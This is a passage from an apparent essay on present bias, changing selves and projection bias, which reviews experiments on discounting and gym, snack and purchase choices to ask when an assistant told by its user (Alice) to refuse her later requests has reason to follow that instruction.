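Economists often avoid comparing utilities by using a weaker test, named after Vilfredo Pareto, in which one course of action is better than another only if every self prefers it. For the single gym visit, neither going nor staying at home is better by this test, because Monday's self wants to stay at home and the other two want her to go.

Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, show that the test is much more informative about choices that recur. They were responding to critics who asked why economists should judge a person's whole life by the wishes of her first self. In their main example, a person owns a fruit tree. She can eat each fruit on the day it appears, when it is worth 1, or let it ripen and eat it the next day, when it is worth 2. Her β is 0.4 and her δ is 1, so a ripe fruit tomorrow is worth only 0.8 to her today. She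 foresees that she will feel the same way about every fruit, and she eats them all unripe.

Suppose fruit appears on days 1 and 2, the tree dies after day 3, and no self cares about fruit already eaten. The table shows what each self thinks of the two ways of eating.

| Self | Eating every fruit unripe | Letting every fruit ripen |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Day 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Day 2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
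| Day 3 | 0 | 2.0 |

Every self prefers that all the fruit be left to ripen, though no self will wait voluntarily. The self on day 1 loses only 0.2 by waiting, because she gives up a fruit worth 1 now for a ripe one worth 0.8 to her, and she gains 0.4 because the arrangement also makes the self on day 2 wait. If there were only one fruit, she would object, because no other self's waiting would benefit her. If ripe fruit tasted only a third better than unripe, the selves would agree once there were at least six days. Caliendo and Findley find similar thresholds, between four and nine occasions, when a person divides a cake over time. The result also holds if selves care about past consumption, but it fails if each self cares only about its own consumption.

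The same reasoning applies to the gym. Suppose the person could go on four successive days, each time with an effort of 6 and a benefit of 8 the next day. On the first day, she values all four visits together at −6 + ½ × (4 × 8 − 3 × 6), or +1, compared with 0 for never going. The planner and all the later selves also prefer the four visits. With three visits, she would be indifferent on the first day. Alice's figures are the same with the signs reversed, so all her selves would rather have the assistant refuse her four evenings in a row than let her order every time. The test does not settle whether the assistant should refuse tonight's burger alone.

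If all of a person's selves agree on a standing arrangement, that is a strong argument for it, because nobody can complain that it sacrifices one self to another. But whether they agree depends on the alternative. Alice's selves agree that refusing a burger every evening is better than giving in every evening, but they may disagree about whether it is better than having one once a week.

### Ainslie's bargaining selves

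Every self would accept the four gym visits, but none of them likes that plan best. On the first day, she would most like to stay at home and leave the other three visits to her later selves, which is worth +3 to her. If each self reasons this way, she never goes to the gym.

The psychologist George Ainslie compares this situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he describes willpower as a bargain between successive selves. Since these selves never meet to negotiate, a person treats today's choice as evidence of what she will do on similar occasions, and adopts a personal rule such as "I go to the gym on weekdays". If she believes that skipping today means she will skip the next three visits, she compares the +1 for going to all four with 0 for going to none, and she goes even though her β is still 1/2.

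The bargain works best when the series has no known end. On the last of four visits, she has no later visits to protect, so going is worth −2 to her and she stays at home. If she foresees this, going on the third visit can no longer protect the fourth, so she skips the third too, and the same reasoning leads her to skip the second and the first.

Bratman objects to McClennen that the self who made a bargain is no longer there to respond when a later self breaks it. Ainslie's account helps with this objection because it doesn't need anyone to respond. A person who breaks her rule loses confidence that she will keep it in future, and so loses her reason to make an effort today.

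Personal rules also have drawbacks. People look for exceptions that won't count as precedents, such as a birthday, and a clever person can find one every day. A rule against all fast food is easier to enforce than a rule against eating too much of it, so people may adopt stricter rules than they need. Some people may then lose all faith in a rule after a single lapse, while others follow their rules so rigidly that they can't enjoy a harmless treat.

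An assistant that took this view seriously might help Alice bargain. When she says tonight is special, it could tell her that she has said so on four of the last five evenings. She would still decide whether to have the burger, but she would find it harder to pretend that her choice was only about tonight.

### Desires that a person has lost

If all of a person's selves count, her past selves presumably do too. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought this absurd. He imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. At fifty, the man no longer wants to, and it seems silly to say that the boy's desire gives him any reason to go.

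Chris Heathwood discusses a version in which someone wants all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but his tastes change a week beforehand. Brandt concluded from such cases that no theory of welfare based on satisfying desires could work, but Heathwood thinks they only show that the theory needs improving. The usual repair is to count a desire only if the person still has it when it is satisfied. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, gives an example that makes this repair attractive. Someone wants to climb Everest in two years' time, comes to dread the idea, and is then forced to climb it anyway. It is hard to see how the climb benefits him.

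Parfit's own case is harder to dismiss. When he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. Unlike a child's wish for a birthday treat, which usually depends on his still enjoying it, an ambition or an ideal is often unconditional in this way, so losing the desire does not automatically cancel it. Parfit asked whether his old ambition gave him a reason to write poems when he no longer wished to. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, reports that Krister Bykvist would say it did not, because past preferences count only if present ones support them. But Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that satisfying desires a person no longer holds does affect her well-being.

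Pettigrew argues that a person may give some weight to what their past selves wanted. He imagines Blandine, who gave up much of her youth to practise music and study, so that she could one day play in a band and still earn a living. She recently lost interest in music and now wants to become a physicist. Her earlier efforts at school helped her win a university place. Pettigrew compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother made sacrifices for her education and hoped that she would go to university. It would be reasonable for the granddaughter to give some weight to that hope, and he thinks Blandine may treat her past selves in the same way. He also argues that a person sometimes has a duty to give their past selves this weight, provided that the benefit they received from those selves' sacrifices was just.

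Pettigrew's argument explains why the roller coaster case seems so weak. The six-year-old gave up nothing for the man of fifty, and the two have little in common. But gratitude to oneself may not work the way gratitude to a grandmother does. The grandmother never changed her mind, whereas Blandine did, and Blandine might say that the sacrifices were her own, so she is free to disregard them. Pettigrew replies that her past selves, like the grandmother, kept their values for as long as they existed, but this will persuade only someone who already thinks of a person as a group of selves.

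An agent also has to make sure that a desire has really gone. Pettigrew considers a lifelong atheist who, terrified on his deathbed, wants to call a priest. Pettigrew thinks the man probably still holds his old values and is tempted to act against them. If so, his present values alone are enough reason to advise him against the call. The case would be different for a woman who converted after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and was fatally injured on the way home, because her values had changed before she was afraid.

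### Choices that create the selves who judge them

Aneri's future as a contented police officer depends on her joining the police. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that many important choices are like this. Having a first child, for example, can change what a person values, and she cannot know beforehand what it will be like. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier called choices that transform people "big decisions". This is awkward for an agent that tries to serve all of a person's selves, because its advice helps determine which selves will exist.

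Asking whether a person will be glad afterwards doesn't settle whether she should have children, because she can be glad either way. Parents often love the life they have, and so do people without children. She can also be sorry either way. Bykvist imagines someone deciding whether to marry who knows that, married or single, he will come to prefer the alternative. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist concludes that what matters is how a person feels about a life while leading it, not how she would have felt about it if she had never led it.

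Pettigrew's average follows the same principle. He illustrates it with two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats the sorbet. On the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then eats the chocolate. He will prefer chocolate either way, but he should obviously choose the first menu, because he will love what he gets. He should compare how much he would value each life while living it.

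Paul objects that someone who cannot imagine parenthood cannot say how much she would value it. On Pettigrew's account, she can treat this like any other uncertainty and assign probabilities to the different ways her values might develop. Paul doubts that a choice based on evidence from other parents would be authentic. An agent may have no better evidence to offer, and averages across other parents may be a poor guide to how her own values would develop.

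Viganò suggests a way to respect future selves without predicting what they will want. She argues that a person's present self has more power than their future selves only because it comes first, and that this does not give it a stronger claim. The present self should therefore protect what anyone would need to pursue their own values, such as health and education. A young athlete may specialise in her sport, but she should also keep up her schooling in case she later wants another life.

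An agent that can influence its principal has a further reason for caution. Pettigrew discusses this problem in a later paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any. Defenders of nudging often say that a nudge is legitimate if the person approves of it by her own values, but her approval afterwards is weak evidence of legitimacy if the nudge changed those values. In Carroll and colleagues' story, Alice ends up happy with a diet that would once have horrified her, and an assistant that counted all her selves equally might claim this as a success.

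Giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one would protect Alice from this, but it would also give less weight to selves who have changed for the better. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Fernanda, who must make a binding choice now about a tenth of her pension. She currently wants to spend it on quirky portraits, but she knows that once retired she would rather give it to charity. Weighting by similarity favours the portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least reasonable to give the charitable self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's formula allows almost any choice of weights, including this one, so an agent acting for Fernanda would have to judge which of her values are better before it could use the formula to decide what to do.

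## How strong and how common present bias is

The gym-goer and Alice examples set β at 1/2, which keeps the arithmetic easy and makes the reversals large. With an effort of 6 and a benefit of 8, the gym-goer stays at home only if her β is below 0.75, and Alice orders her burger under the same condition. Above 0.75, both keep to their plans, although they are still biased towards the present. So an agent that wants to treat a later wish as an error needs to know roughly where real people's β lies.

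An agent also needs to know whether time changed the person's wish. In an experiment, someone who takes the smaller, earlier reward because she is short of cash or distrusts the promise of a later one can look exactly like someone who discounts hyperbolically.

### Pigeons and imaginary lottery winnings

Some of the earliest laboratory preference reversals came from pigeons. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control* (1972), Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green let pigeons choose between two seconds' access to grain at once and four seconds' access after a four-second wait. The birds took the small immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. Both keys were followed by the same pause, after which one offered the original two options and the other offered only the larger, delayed reward. When the pause was short, the birds pecked the key that offered both options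 and then took the small reward, but when it was long, they pecked the key that offered only the larger one.

A hyperbolic curve predicts this switch. If k is 1 per second, the bird should value the two rewards equally three seconds before the smaller one is due, and prefer the larger at any earlier time. George Ainslie's *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974) reports a similar result. Three of his ten birds learned to peck an early key that removed a later temptation, and they did not peck it when it had no such effect.

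People can borrow against future payments, so their choices between sums of money may not show how strongly they prefer to consume sooner. Experiments that reward pigeons with grain avoid this problem, but the delays lasted seconds, and most of Ainslie's birds never learned to commit in advance to the larger, later reward.

In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981), Richard Thaler asked people to imagine that they had won some money and to give the smallest amount that would make waiting for it worthwhile. Instead of $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. With continuous compounding, these imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. At the one-month rate, the answer for a year would have been about $474, not $50. People who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow also tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day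 to one in a year. This is the subject's best-known example, which also comes from Thaler and is repeated by Abbring and colleagues.

Thaler's respondents answered only once, and the money was hypothetical. Nobody asked them again a year later to see who had changed their mind about the apples.

### Why money is a poor measure

Many later experimenters offered real payments and compared near choices with distant ones. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) cites two fairly typical studies, one with hypothetical sums and one with real ones. In each, a little under half of the people answered the near and distant choices differently. Of those people, about 60 per cent in the first study and 80 per cent in the second showed present bias.

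A person can enjoy money before or after the date she receives it. Suppose she can have $100 today or $105 in a week, and her credit card charges 20 per cent interest a year, or about 0.4 per cent a week. However impatient she is, she does best to choose the $105, put tonight's dinner on the card and pay it off next week. If she reasons this way, her choice depends on her borrowing costs and doesn't measure how strongly she favours the present.

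She may also doubt that the later payment will arrive. Thaler raised this problem in 1981, when he wondered whether people would believe that an experimenter would pay them in five years. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How Soon Is Now?*, add that collecting a later payment may be more trouble than taking cash at the end of a session. Either concern makes a person look present-biased when she isn't. Augenblick and colleagues report that in several studies designed to control for both, time inconsistency over money almost disappeared on average.

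That evidence is not conclusive, because some of those studies paid the "immediate" sum only later in the day. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether a few hours matter. They paid 494 people in Kenya by mobile phone, either straight after the session or at the close of the business day. They estimated β at between 0.90 and 0.92 when the money came straight away, but found no present bias when it came at the end of the day.

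The finding is hard to reconcile with that of Augenblick and colleagues, who paid students cash immediately and still found almost no bias. Poverty may explain part of the difference. People with little access to credit may have to spend money when they get it, so for them being paid is closer to consuming something right away. In a 2022 experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high-school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food, and their measures also predicted the students' drinking and school results. Even so, a measure that depends so heavily on a person's access to credit and the exact time of payment is a weak basis for overruling her.

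### Measuring bias with dull work

Augenblick and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people to schedule unpleasant work, which people can't borrow or save. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks. The tasks were transcribing blurred Greek letters and clearing rows in the computer game Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, the participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3 at several exchange rates. At one rate, every task done in week 2 saved half a task in week 3. In week 2, with the work imminent, they divided the same tasks again without seeing their first answers. A random draw decided which of their choices they had to carry out.

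Everyone who finished received $100 at the end, so postponing work did not postpone pay. Each person also had to do ten tasks of each job every week whatever she chose, so she could not avoid logging in by shifting all her work to one date.

The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when choosing in advance. When week 2 came, they chose 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. To estimate β from this, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that tasks grow more tiresome as they pile up, so a person with no bias prefers to spread them out. They estimated a β of 0.89. In their model, a person with that β who faces an even exchange rate would plan to split 50 tasks equally between the two weeks, but on the day would do only about 21 or 22 and leave the rest for the following week. For money, the same people had a β of 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which choices went into the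 estimate.

The revisions leaned one way. A defender of the latest wish might say that people were busier in week 2 than they had expected, and some surely were. But others must have had more free time than they expected, and across 80 people such surprises should roughly cancel out unless people are habitually too optimistic about their future free time.

Halevy has more specific doubts. Participants made their first choices in a laboratory and their second online, so the setting changed as well as the date. The first choices also had only a 10 per cent chance of counting, against 90 per cent for the second, and he argues that this imbalance alone could produce inconsistency. Augenblick and colleagues removed the imbalance in a replication, and by Halevy's account the difference in effort was then statistically significant only at high exchange rates.

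A later experiment supports the original finding. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 people over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, immediately or on later dates. The participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. Smooth hyperbolic discounting would also produce a noticeable difference between tomorrow and next month. A single drop between now and all later dates is what the quasi-hyperbolic model assumes, and it makes setting β to 1 a more meaningful correction.

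The usual method may understate the bias. In most of these experiments, each choice has only a small chance of counting, so a person deciding what to do "now" is deciding about something that probably won't happen. In a paper not yet peer-reviewed, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was about to start. He found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to count. This is only one experiment, so it doesn't settle whether other estimates are too low.

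### Asking the same people again

Halevy also used money in his own experiment, but he asked the same people again later, which most earlier studies had not done. His participants were first-year students at the University of British Columbia who came to a tutorial every week anyway, so a later payment required no extra trip. They chose between $100 and a sum of $99 to $110 paid a week later. On the first day, they made these choices both for $100 paid that day and for $100 paid in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again.

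The table sorts the 117 students in his main analysis by two comparisons. The rows show whether a student was equally patient about the near and the distant payment on the first day. The columns show whether she was still as patient about the distant payment when it came due.

| First-day answers | Kept to the distant choice | Changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Near and distant choices agreed | 41 | 25 |
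| Near and distant choices differed | 15 | 36 |

An experimenter who used only the first day's data would have misjudged 40 of the 117 people, or about a third. He would have classed 15 consistent people as inconsistent and missed 25 who later changed their minds.

Sixty-one students, or 52 per cent, were time-inconsistent. That share falls to 40 per cent if one-dollar differences are ignored. Of the 61, only 37 became less patient when the payment drew near, while the other 24 became more patient. This split is not reliably different from chance. Only three students in the whole group fitted the textbook pattern exactly, with a bias towards the present that stayed the same from month to month. A second experiment with 59 students gave similar results.

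A shortage of cash seems to explain many of the reversals towards the present. On at least one of the two dates, 25 students refused to wait a week even for an extra 10 per cent, and they account for 18 of the 37 reversals towards the present. Of the 41 other inconsistent students, fewer than half moved towards the present. A student who unexpectedly needs the money for rent this week is responding to a change in her circumstances rather than to temptation, and her earlier self would probably agree with her.

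Exact agreement is a strict test, since people asked twice about small sums will often change their answers slightly. And because students can borrow, the experiment may reveal little about choices involving burgers or exercise. But Halevy's result is a serious warning for an agent that handles someone's money. An agent that treated every change of mind among these students as present bias would have been wrong about the direction of the change in four cases out of ten.

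### Pooled estimates

Meta-analyses combine estimates from many studies and try to correct for the tendency to publish striking results. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all using the method in which people divide a budget between two dates. They found that people are present-biased on average and that the estimates vary a great deal. Whether the reward was money or something else explained more of the variation than any other factor, though this was less clear after they corrected for modest over-reporting of present bias.

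*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, is a larger analysis that covers 86 studies and several methods. Its pooled figures are listed alongside the single experiments below.

| Source | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | Money | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Money, paid at once | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Money | 0.94 (95% interval 0.91 to 0.97) |
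| Augenblick and colleagues | Effort | 0.89 |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Effort | 0.83 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Anything but money | 0.75 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.86) |

Cheung and colleagues found that present bias is weakest for money, stronger for effort, and strongest for things people consume. Their estimate for money depends on how they correct for selective reporting and which studies they include. It was 0.87 in their 2021 draft and 0.94 in the published paper. They found no sign of selective reporting in the non-monetary studies.

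At the average β of 0.75, Alice would be indifferent between ordering the burger and keeping to her plan. With the same β, the gym-goer breaks her plan only when the benefit lies between 6 and 8, whereas with a β of 1/2 she breaks it for any benefit between 6 and 12. In Laibson's example of the worker choosing an effort level, the worker loses about 6 per cent of the possible value with a β of 0.75 and little more than 1 per cent with a β of 0.89. So the average bias is worth correcting where temptations recur, but for most single choices it is too small to justify much interference.

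An agent serves individuals, however, and they differ. In Augenblick and colleagues' effort experiment, 56 per cent of people were present-biased, but 29 per cent had the opposite bias and took on more work when the day came. An agent could not have told the two groups apart from their choices about money, because the estimates of β for money and effort were almost uncorrelated. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, though, found a moderate correlation between present bias for money and for food among the Chinese students. An assistant that has watched Alice save diligently for a pension still knows rather little about her food choices.

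The widest survey, *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (Ruggeri et al., 2022), asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about earlier and later sums of money in their local currencies. The familiar anomalies, including present bias, appeared at fairly consistent rates around the world. People on low incomes were not significantly more prone to them, although people's choices did correlate with their country's inequality and financial conditions. This is good evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to American students. But the sums were hypothetical and participants answered only once, so by Halevy's standard the survey shows how common the pattern is on a given day, not how many people go back on their plans.

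### Risk

Choices can look hyperbolic because of present bias, but also because people doubt that a promised reward will arrive. Such doubt need not lead anyone to break a plan, as in the earlier example of the payer who might default. It might explain the choices of fifteen of Halevy's students, whose near and distant choices differed but who stuck to the distant one. About half of them were more patient about the distant payment, as this explanation requires. The others were less patient about it, perhaps because they expected to miss tutorials towards the end of term.

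Such a person has no mistake to correct, because she later makes the choice she planned. An agent can help her only by making the later reward more secure.

Risk can also produce reversals. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger in which the earlier payment was certain and the later one had an 80 per cent chance of arriving. People favoured the certain payment. When the chances were 50 per cent for the earlier payment and 40 per cent for the later one, people seemed more patient, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the earlier one. They were attracted by certainty, which today's rewards usually have and next month's usually lack. Reddinger's result is consistent with this, since the bias he measured was much larger when the choice was sure to count.

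If certainty tempts Alice, her evening request may still conflict with her morning one, and an agent might reasonably call the evening request an error. But setting β to 1 would correct for present bias, which would not be the cause. She would be just as tempted by a pleasure she was sure to get next week, and she might not be tempted tonight if the restaurant often ran out of burgers.

### Subadditive discounting

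Daniel Read (*Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, 2001) proposed that people discount more in total when they consider a period in parts than when they consider it as a whole. Suppose that, when asked about eight months at a time, someone discounts a reward to 80 per cent of its value for each period. Three periods leave 51 per cent. Asked about the full two years at once, she might discount it only to 60 per cent. Her yearly discount rate would then look lower over two years than over eight months, as in Thaler's data, where every interval began today and only its length changed.

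Read found strong evidence of this effect. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will discount a period less when it lies further off, but he found no evidence of this for an eight-month period. If he is right about a given person, her choice depends on the length of the gap between two rewards, not on how near it is. The passage of time would not reverse her plans, because the gap stays the same as the rewards approach.

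An agent should then consider how its own questions may affect the answers. Alice might give one answer when it asks her to weigh tonight's burger against how she will feel tomorrow, and another when it asks about her health in a year. She might give both answers at breakfast, so the time of day wouldn't show which one to trust. Subadditivity cannot explain every change of mind, though, because in the effort experiments the two workdays were a week apart on both occasions and people still changed their minds.

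### Complexity

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea raised a more recent challenge in *Complexity and Time* (2023). They suspected that people discount oddly because valuing a delayed reward is a hard calculation. To test this, they gave participants a version of the problem with no delay. A sum of money shrank by a fixed percentage at each of several steps, and participants received what was left immediately, so the right answer depended only on arithmetic. The participants' valuations still showed the usual anomalies, including apparent present bias. Those who made larger errors in this task, or were less sure of their answers, also behaved more hyperbolically when real delays were involved.

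Confusion could bend a curve in this way. Suppose a sum of money loses 4 per cent of its remaining value at each step, so that it keeps 96 per cent after one step and 61 per cent after twelve. Someone who can't do the calculation might start from a middling figure, such as 70 per cent, and go only halfway from there to the right answer. She would then say 83 per cent after one step and 66 per cent after twelve. She would seem to discount the first step by 17 per cent and each later step by about 2 per cent, and an economist who took the steps for months would conclude that she was strongly biased towards the present.

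Although a person does make mistakes on this account, it undermines the reason for an agent to overrule her in favor of her earlier self, because she is confused about distant rewards as well as near ones. Her apparent patience about the far future comes partly from failing to notice how much the delays add up to. The remedy is to do the arithmetic for her and then let her choose. Alice's assistant could tell her what a burger every night would do to her cholesterol by the spring, which would be more useful to her than a refusal.

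Complexity seems to explain choices about money better than it explains the effort results. The participants in those experiments had done the tasks themselves before choosing, and the arithmetic was no harder in week 2 than in week 1. Random confusion should have moved some people towards more work on the day and others towards less, without lowering the average amount chosen.

### Patience that comes and goes

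*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) instead describes a borrower whose discount factor varies at random from one period to the next. She knows this, plans what to do in each case, and carries out the plan, so her preferences are time-consistent. However, she may overestimate how often she will be patient. In the extreme case where she is sure she always will be, she behaves exactly like a naive person with present bias.

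The two descriptions lead to opposite advice. Economists who assume present bias usually conclude that people borrow too much and repay too late. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, the borrower often consumes too late, because lenders design contracts for the patient person she expects to be. If her expectations are correct, a regulator who faces the same limits as the lenders cannot make her better off.

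The effort experiments don't rule this out, since people who overestimate their future patience would also plan more work than they later choose. But it fits Alice less well, because someone whose patience comes and goes, and who accepts her impatient evenings as part of the plan, has no reason to ask anyone to refuse her then. Alice did ask, and her assistant can learn more from that about how she regards tonight's request than from any published estimate of β.

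## How well people foresee their own later preferences

When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her, she had to predict how hungry she would be, how much she would enjoy the meal and how much she would mind going without it. If she guessed badly, the assistant has less reason to follow her instruction, even if she gave it calmly. Researchers have found that people make mistakes both when they give in to temptations they meant to resist and when they plan ahead based on wrong guesses about what they will want.

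### Snacks chosen a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered to their workplace a week later. The employees could choose an apple, a banana, a chocolate bar or a salty snack. When the researchers returned, they pretended to have no record of the first choice and let everyone choose again. They varied hunger by making some visits just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, which gave them four groups of 50.

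| Appetite at the first choice | Appetite when the snack arrived | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose one on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

The last column follows from the rates at which people switched. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit in advance took an unhealthy snack on the day, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

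Present bias can explain this even though the fruit and the chocolate arrive at the same time, because chocolate gives more of its benefit immediately.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

The third column of the table shows a different error. People's appetite when they chose a snack for the following week swayed their choice, although it was irrelevant because they already knew what time they would eat it. Among people who would be hungry when the snack came, 78 per cent of those who were hungry when choosing picked something unhealthy, against 56 per cent of those who had just had lunch. Among people who would be sated, the figures were 42 and 26 per cent.

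The economist George Loewenstein calls this a hot-cold empathy gap. Someone in a "cold" state, such as calm or fullness, underestimates how much a "hot" one, such as hunger, fear or craving, will change what they want. The gap also runs the other way, as when a very hungry diner orders more than he can eat. In the Amsterdam offices, the gap was about the same size in both directions.

Neither gap accounts for the switch from fruit to chocolate. People in the top and bottom rows chose ahead in the same state of appetite in which they would later eat, so they could judge their later appetite by their current one, but they still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette. He knows the craving because he is feeling it, but he demands self-control of his later self that he won't demand of himself now. That seems a fair reading, although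 nobody asked the employees what they expected to choose on the day, so some who ordered an apple may have believed they would want it.

When someone knows what a craving feels like and still asks to be refused, the instruction resembles Odysseus's. Alice's instruction is weaker if she gives it after a heavy lunch, when she cannot imagine wanting to eat again. She may have asked to be refused only because she thought she would hardly mind.

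The risk of predicting wrongly is greatest for states a person has never been in. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had not yet held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Schelling's patient who agrees to surgery without an anaesthetic is making the same kind of forecast about far worse pain.

### The projection-bias model

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned these findings into a formula. They assume that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the distance. Let u(c, s) be the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state might be her hunger or her habits. If she is now in state s′, she predicts

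ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

With α at 0 she predicts correctly, and with α at 1 she expects to want exactly what she wants now.

Suppose a burger gives Alice a pleasure of 10 when she is ravenous and 2 when she is full, and causes her 8 worth of harm the next day. Suppose also that she has no present bias (β = 1) and that α = ½. After lunch she is full, but she knows she will be ravenous that evening. She predicts that a burger then will give her a pleasure of ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. It seems worth 6 − 8 = −2, so she tells her assistant to refuse her one. In the evening, the burger is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to her, and she asks for it.

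An observer would see the same two messages as in the earlier example of present bias, but this time the evening request is right and the instruction was the mistake. Setting β to 1 would not reveal the mistake, because β is already 1. Loewenstein and colleagues count her change of plan as an inconsistency because she had no new information, but she might well have allowed an exception in the instruction if she had known how hungry she would get.

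The snack data give a rough idea of α. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the choices of people whose appetite was the same at both visits as their true preferences. Of these people, 78 per cent of the hungry and 26 per cent of the sated chose an unhealthy snack, a difference of 52 points. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be sated shifted 36 points towards the sated group's choices, and sated people choosing for a time when they would be hungry shifted 30 points towards the hungry group's. If choices shift in proportion to satisfaction, which is a crude assumption, α was about 0.3 for the people who chose while hungry and 0.4 for those who chose while sated.

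The model also applies to durable goods. Suppose a tent costs 120 and its owner will use it on 20 days, for an average enjoyment of 5 a day. The tent is worth 100 to her, so she should not buy it. On a sunny afternoon, when a day's camping would be worth 10 to her, an α of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 20 × (10 − 5), or 30, to her valuation, and she buys it. On a wet afternoon she would undervalue it. But if she passes the shop every week, one sunny day is enough for her to end up with a tent, because buying it is easier than returning it. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that projection bias makes people buy too many durable goods.

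A self-binding instruction is lopsided in the same way, because Alice can give one on any day but can't easily take it back. She is therefore most likely to give it on the day she feels most disgusted with her diet, and an assistant that takes it at face value will enforce a wish she formed in an unrepresentative mood.

Evidence from real purchases fits the model. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied mail orders of cold-weather items. They estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the customer was 3.95 per cent more likely to return the item. This is a relative rise, so a return rate of 10 per cent would become about 10.4 per cent. The effect is small, but its direction supports the model, since a customer who ordered a coat because she needed one would have no more reason than usual to return it.

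Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that the weather at the time influenced what people bought. Buyers were more drawn to convertibles in warm, sunny weather, even though they would also own the car in winter. Projection bias may explain this, if buyers overestimated how much they would enjoy an open roof in November. But sunshine may simply have drawn their attention to convertibles, without causing that mistake.

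### Gym members

People can misjudge what they will do as well as what they will enjoy. The best-known evidence comes from *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, in which DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 first-time members of three New England health clubs for up to about four years. At two of the clubs, people could pay a monthly fee, usually $70 to $85 without an employer's subsidy, or buy ten visits for $100.

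Members on monthly contracts of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit. Eighty per cent of monthly members would have paid less for the same visits with the pass. Unsubsidised members paid the club about $1,400 on average and could have saved about $600 of it.

Users' forecasts may explain why they chose the contract. They predicted 9.5 visits a month but made only 4.17. At $80 a month, 9.5 visits would have cost about $8.40 each, so the contract would have been a sensible purchase if they had gone as often as they expected.

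A gym-goer who knows she has trouble with self-control might also choose the flat fee, because once she has paid it, each visit is free and she is more likely to go. That could explain the price she pays, but not why she would forecast twice as many visits as she makes. Nor does it explain why monthly members, who pay extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. Those who did leave cancelled more than two full months after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people are overconfident, either about their self-control or about how efficiently they will manage their time. They acknowledge that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could explain most of the other findings.

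Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, found both kinds of misjudgement in the same people. They recruited students and staff at Berkeley who did not exercise regularly, and offered about half of them $100 to go to the gym twice a week for a month. Before and after that month, all 111 people in the final sample predicted how often they would go in five later weeks. To encourage careful predictions, the researchers also had them price vouchers that paid a few dollars per visit. Someone who expects to go three times should value a voucher paying $2 per visit at about $6.

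People predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they made. After a month's experience, they still predicted two to four times too many.

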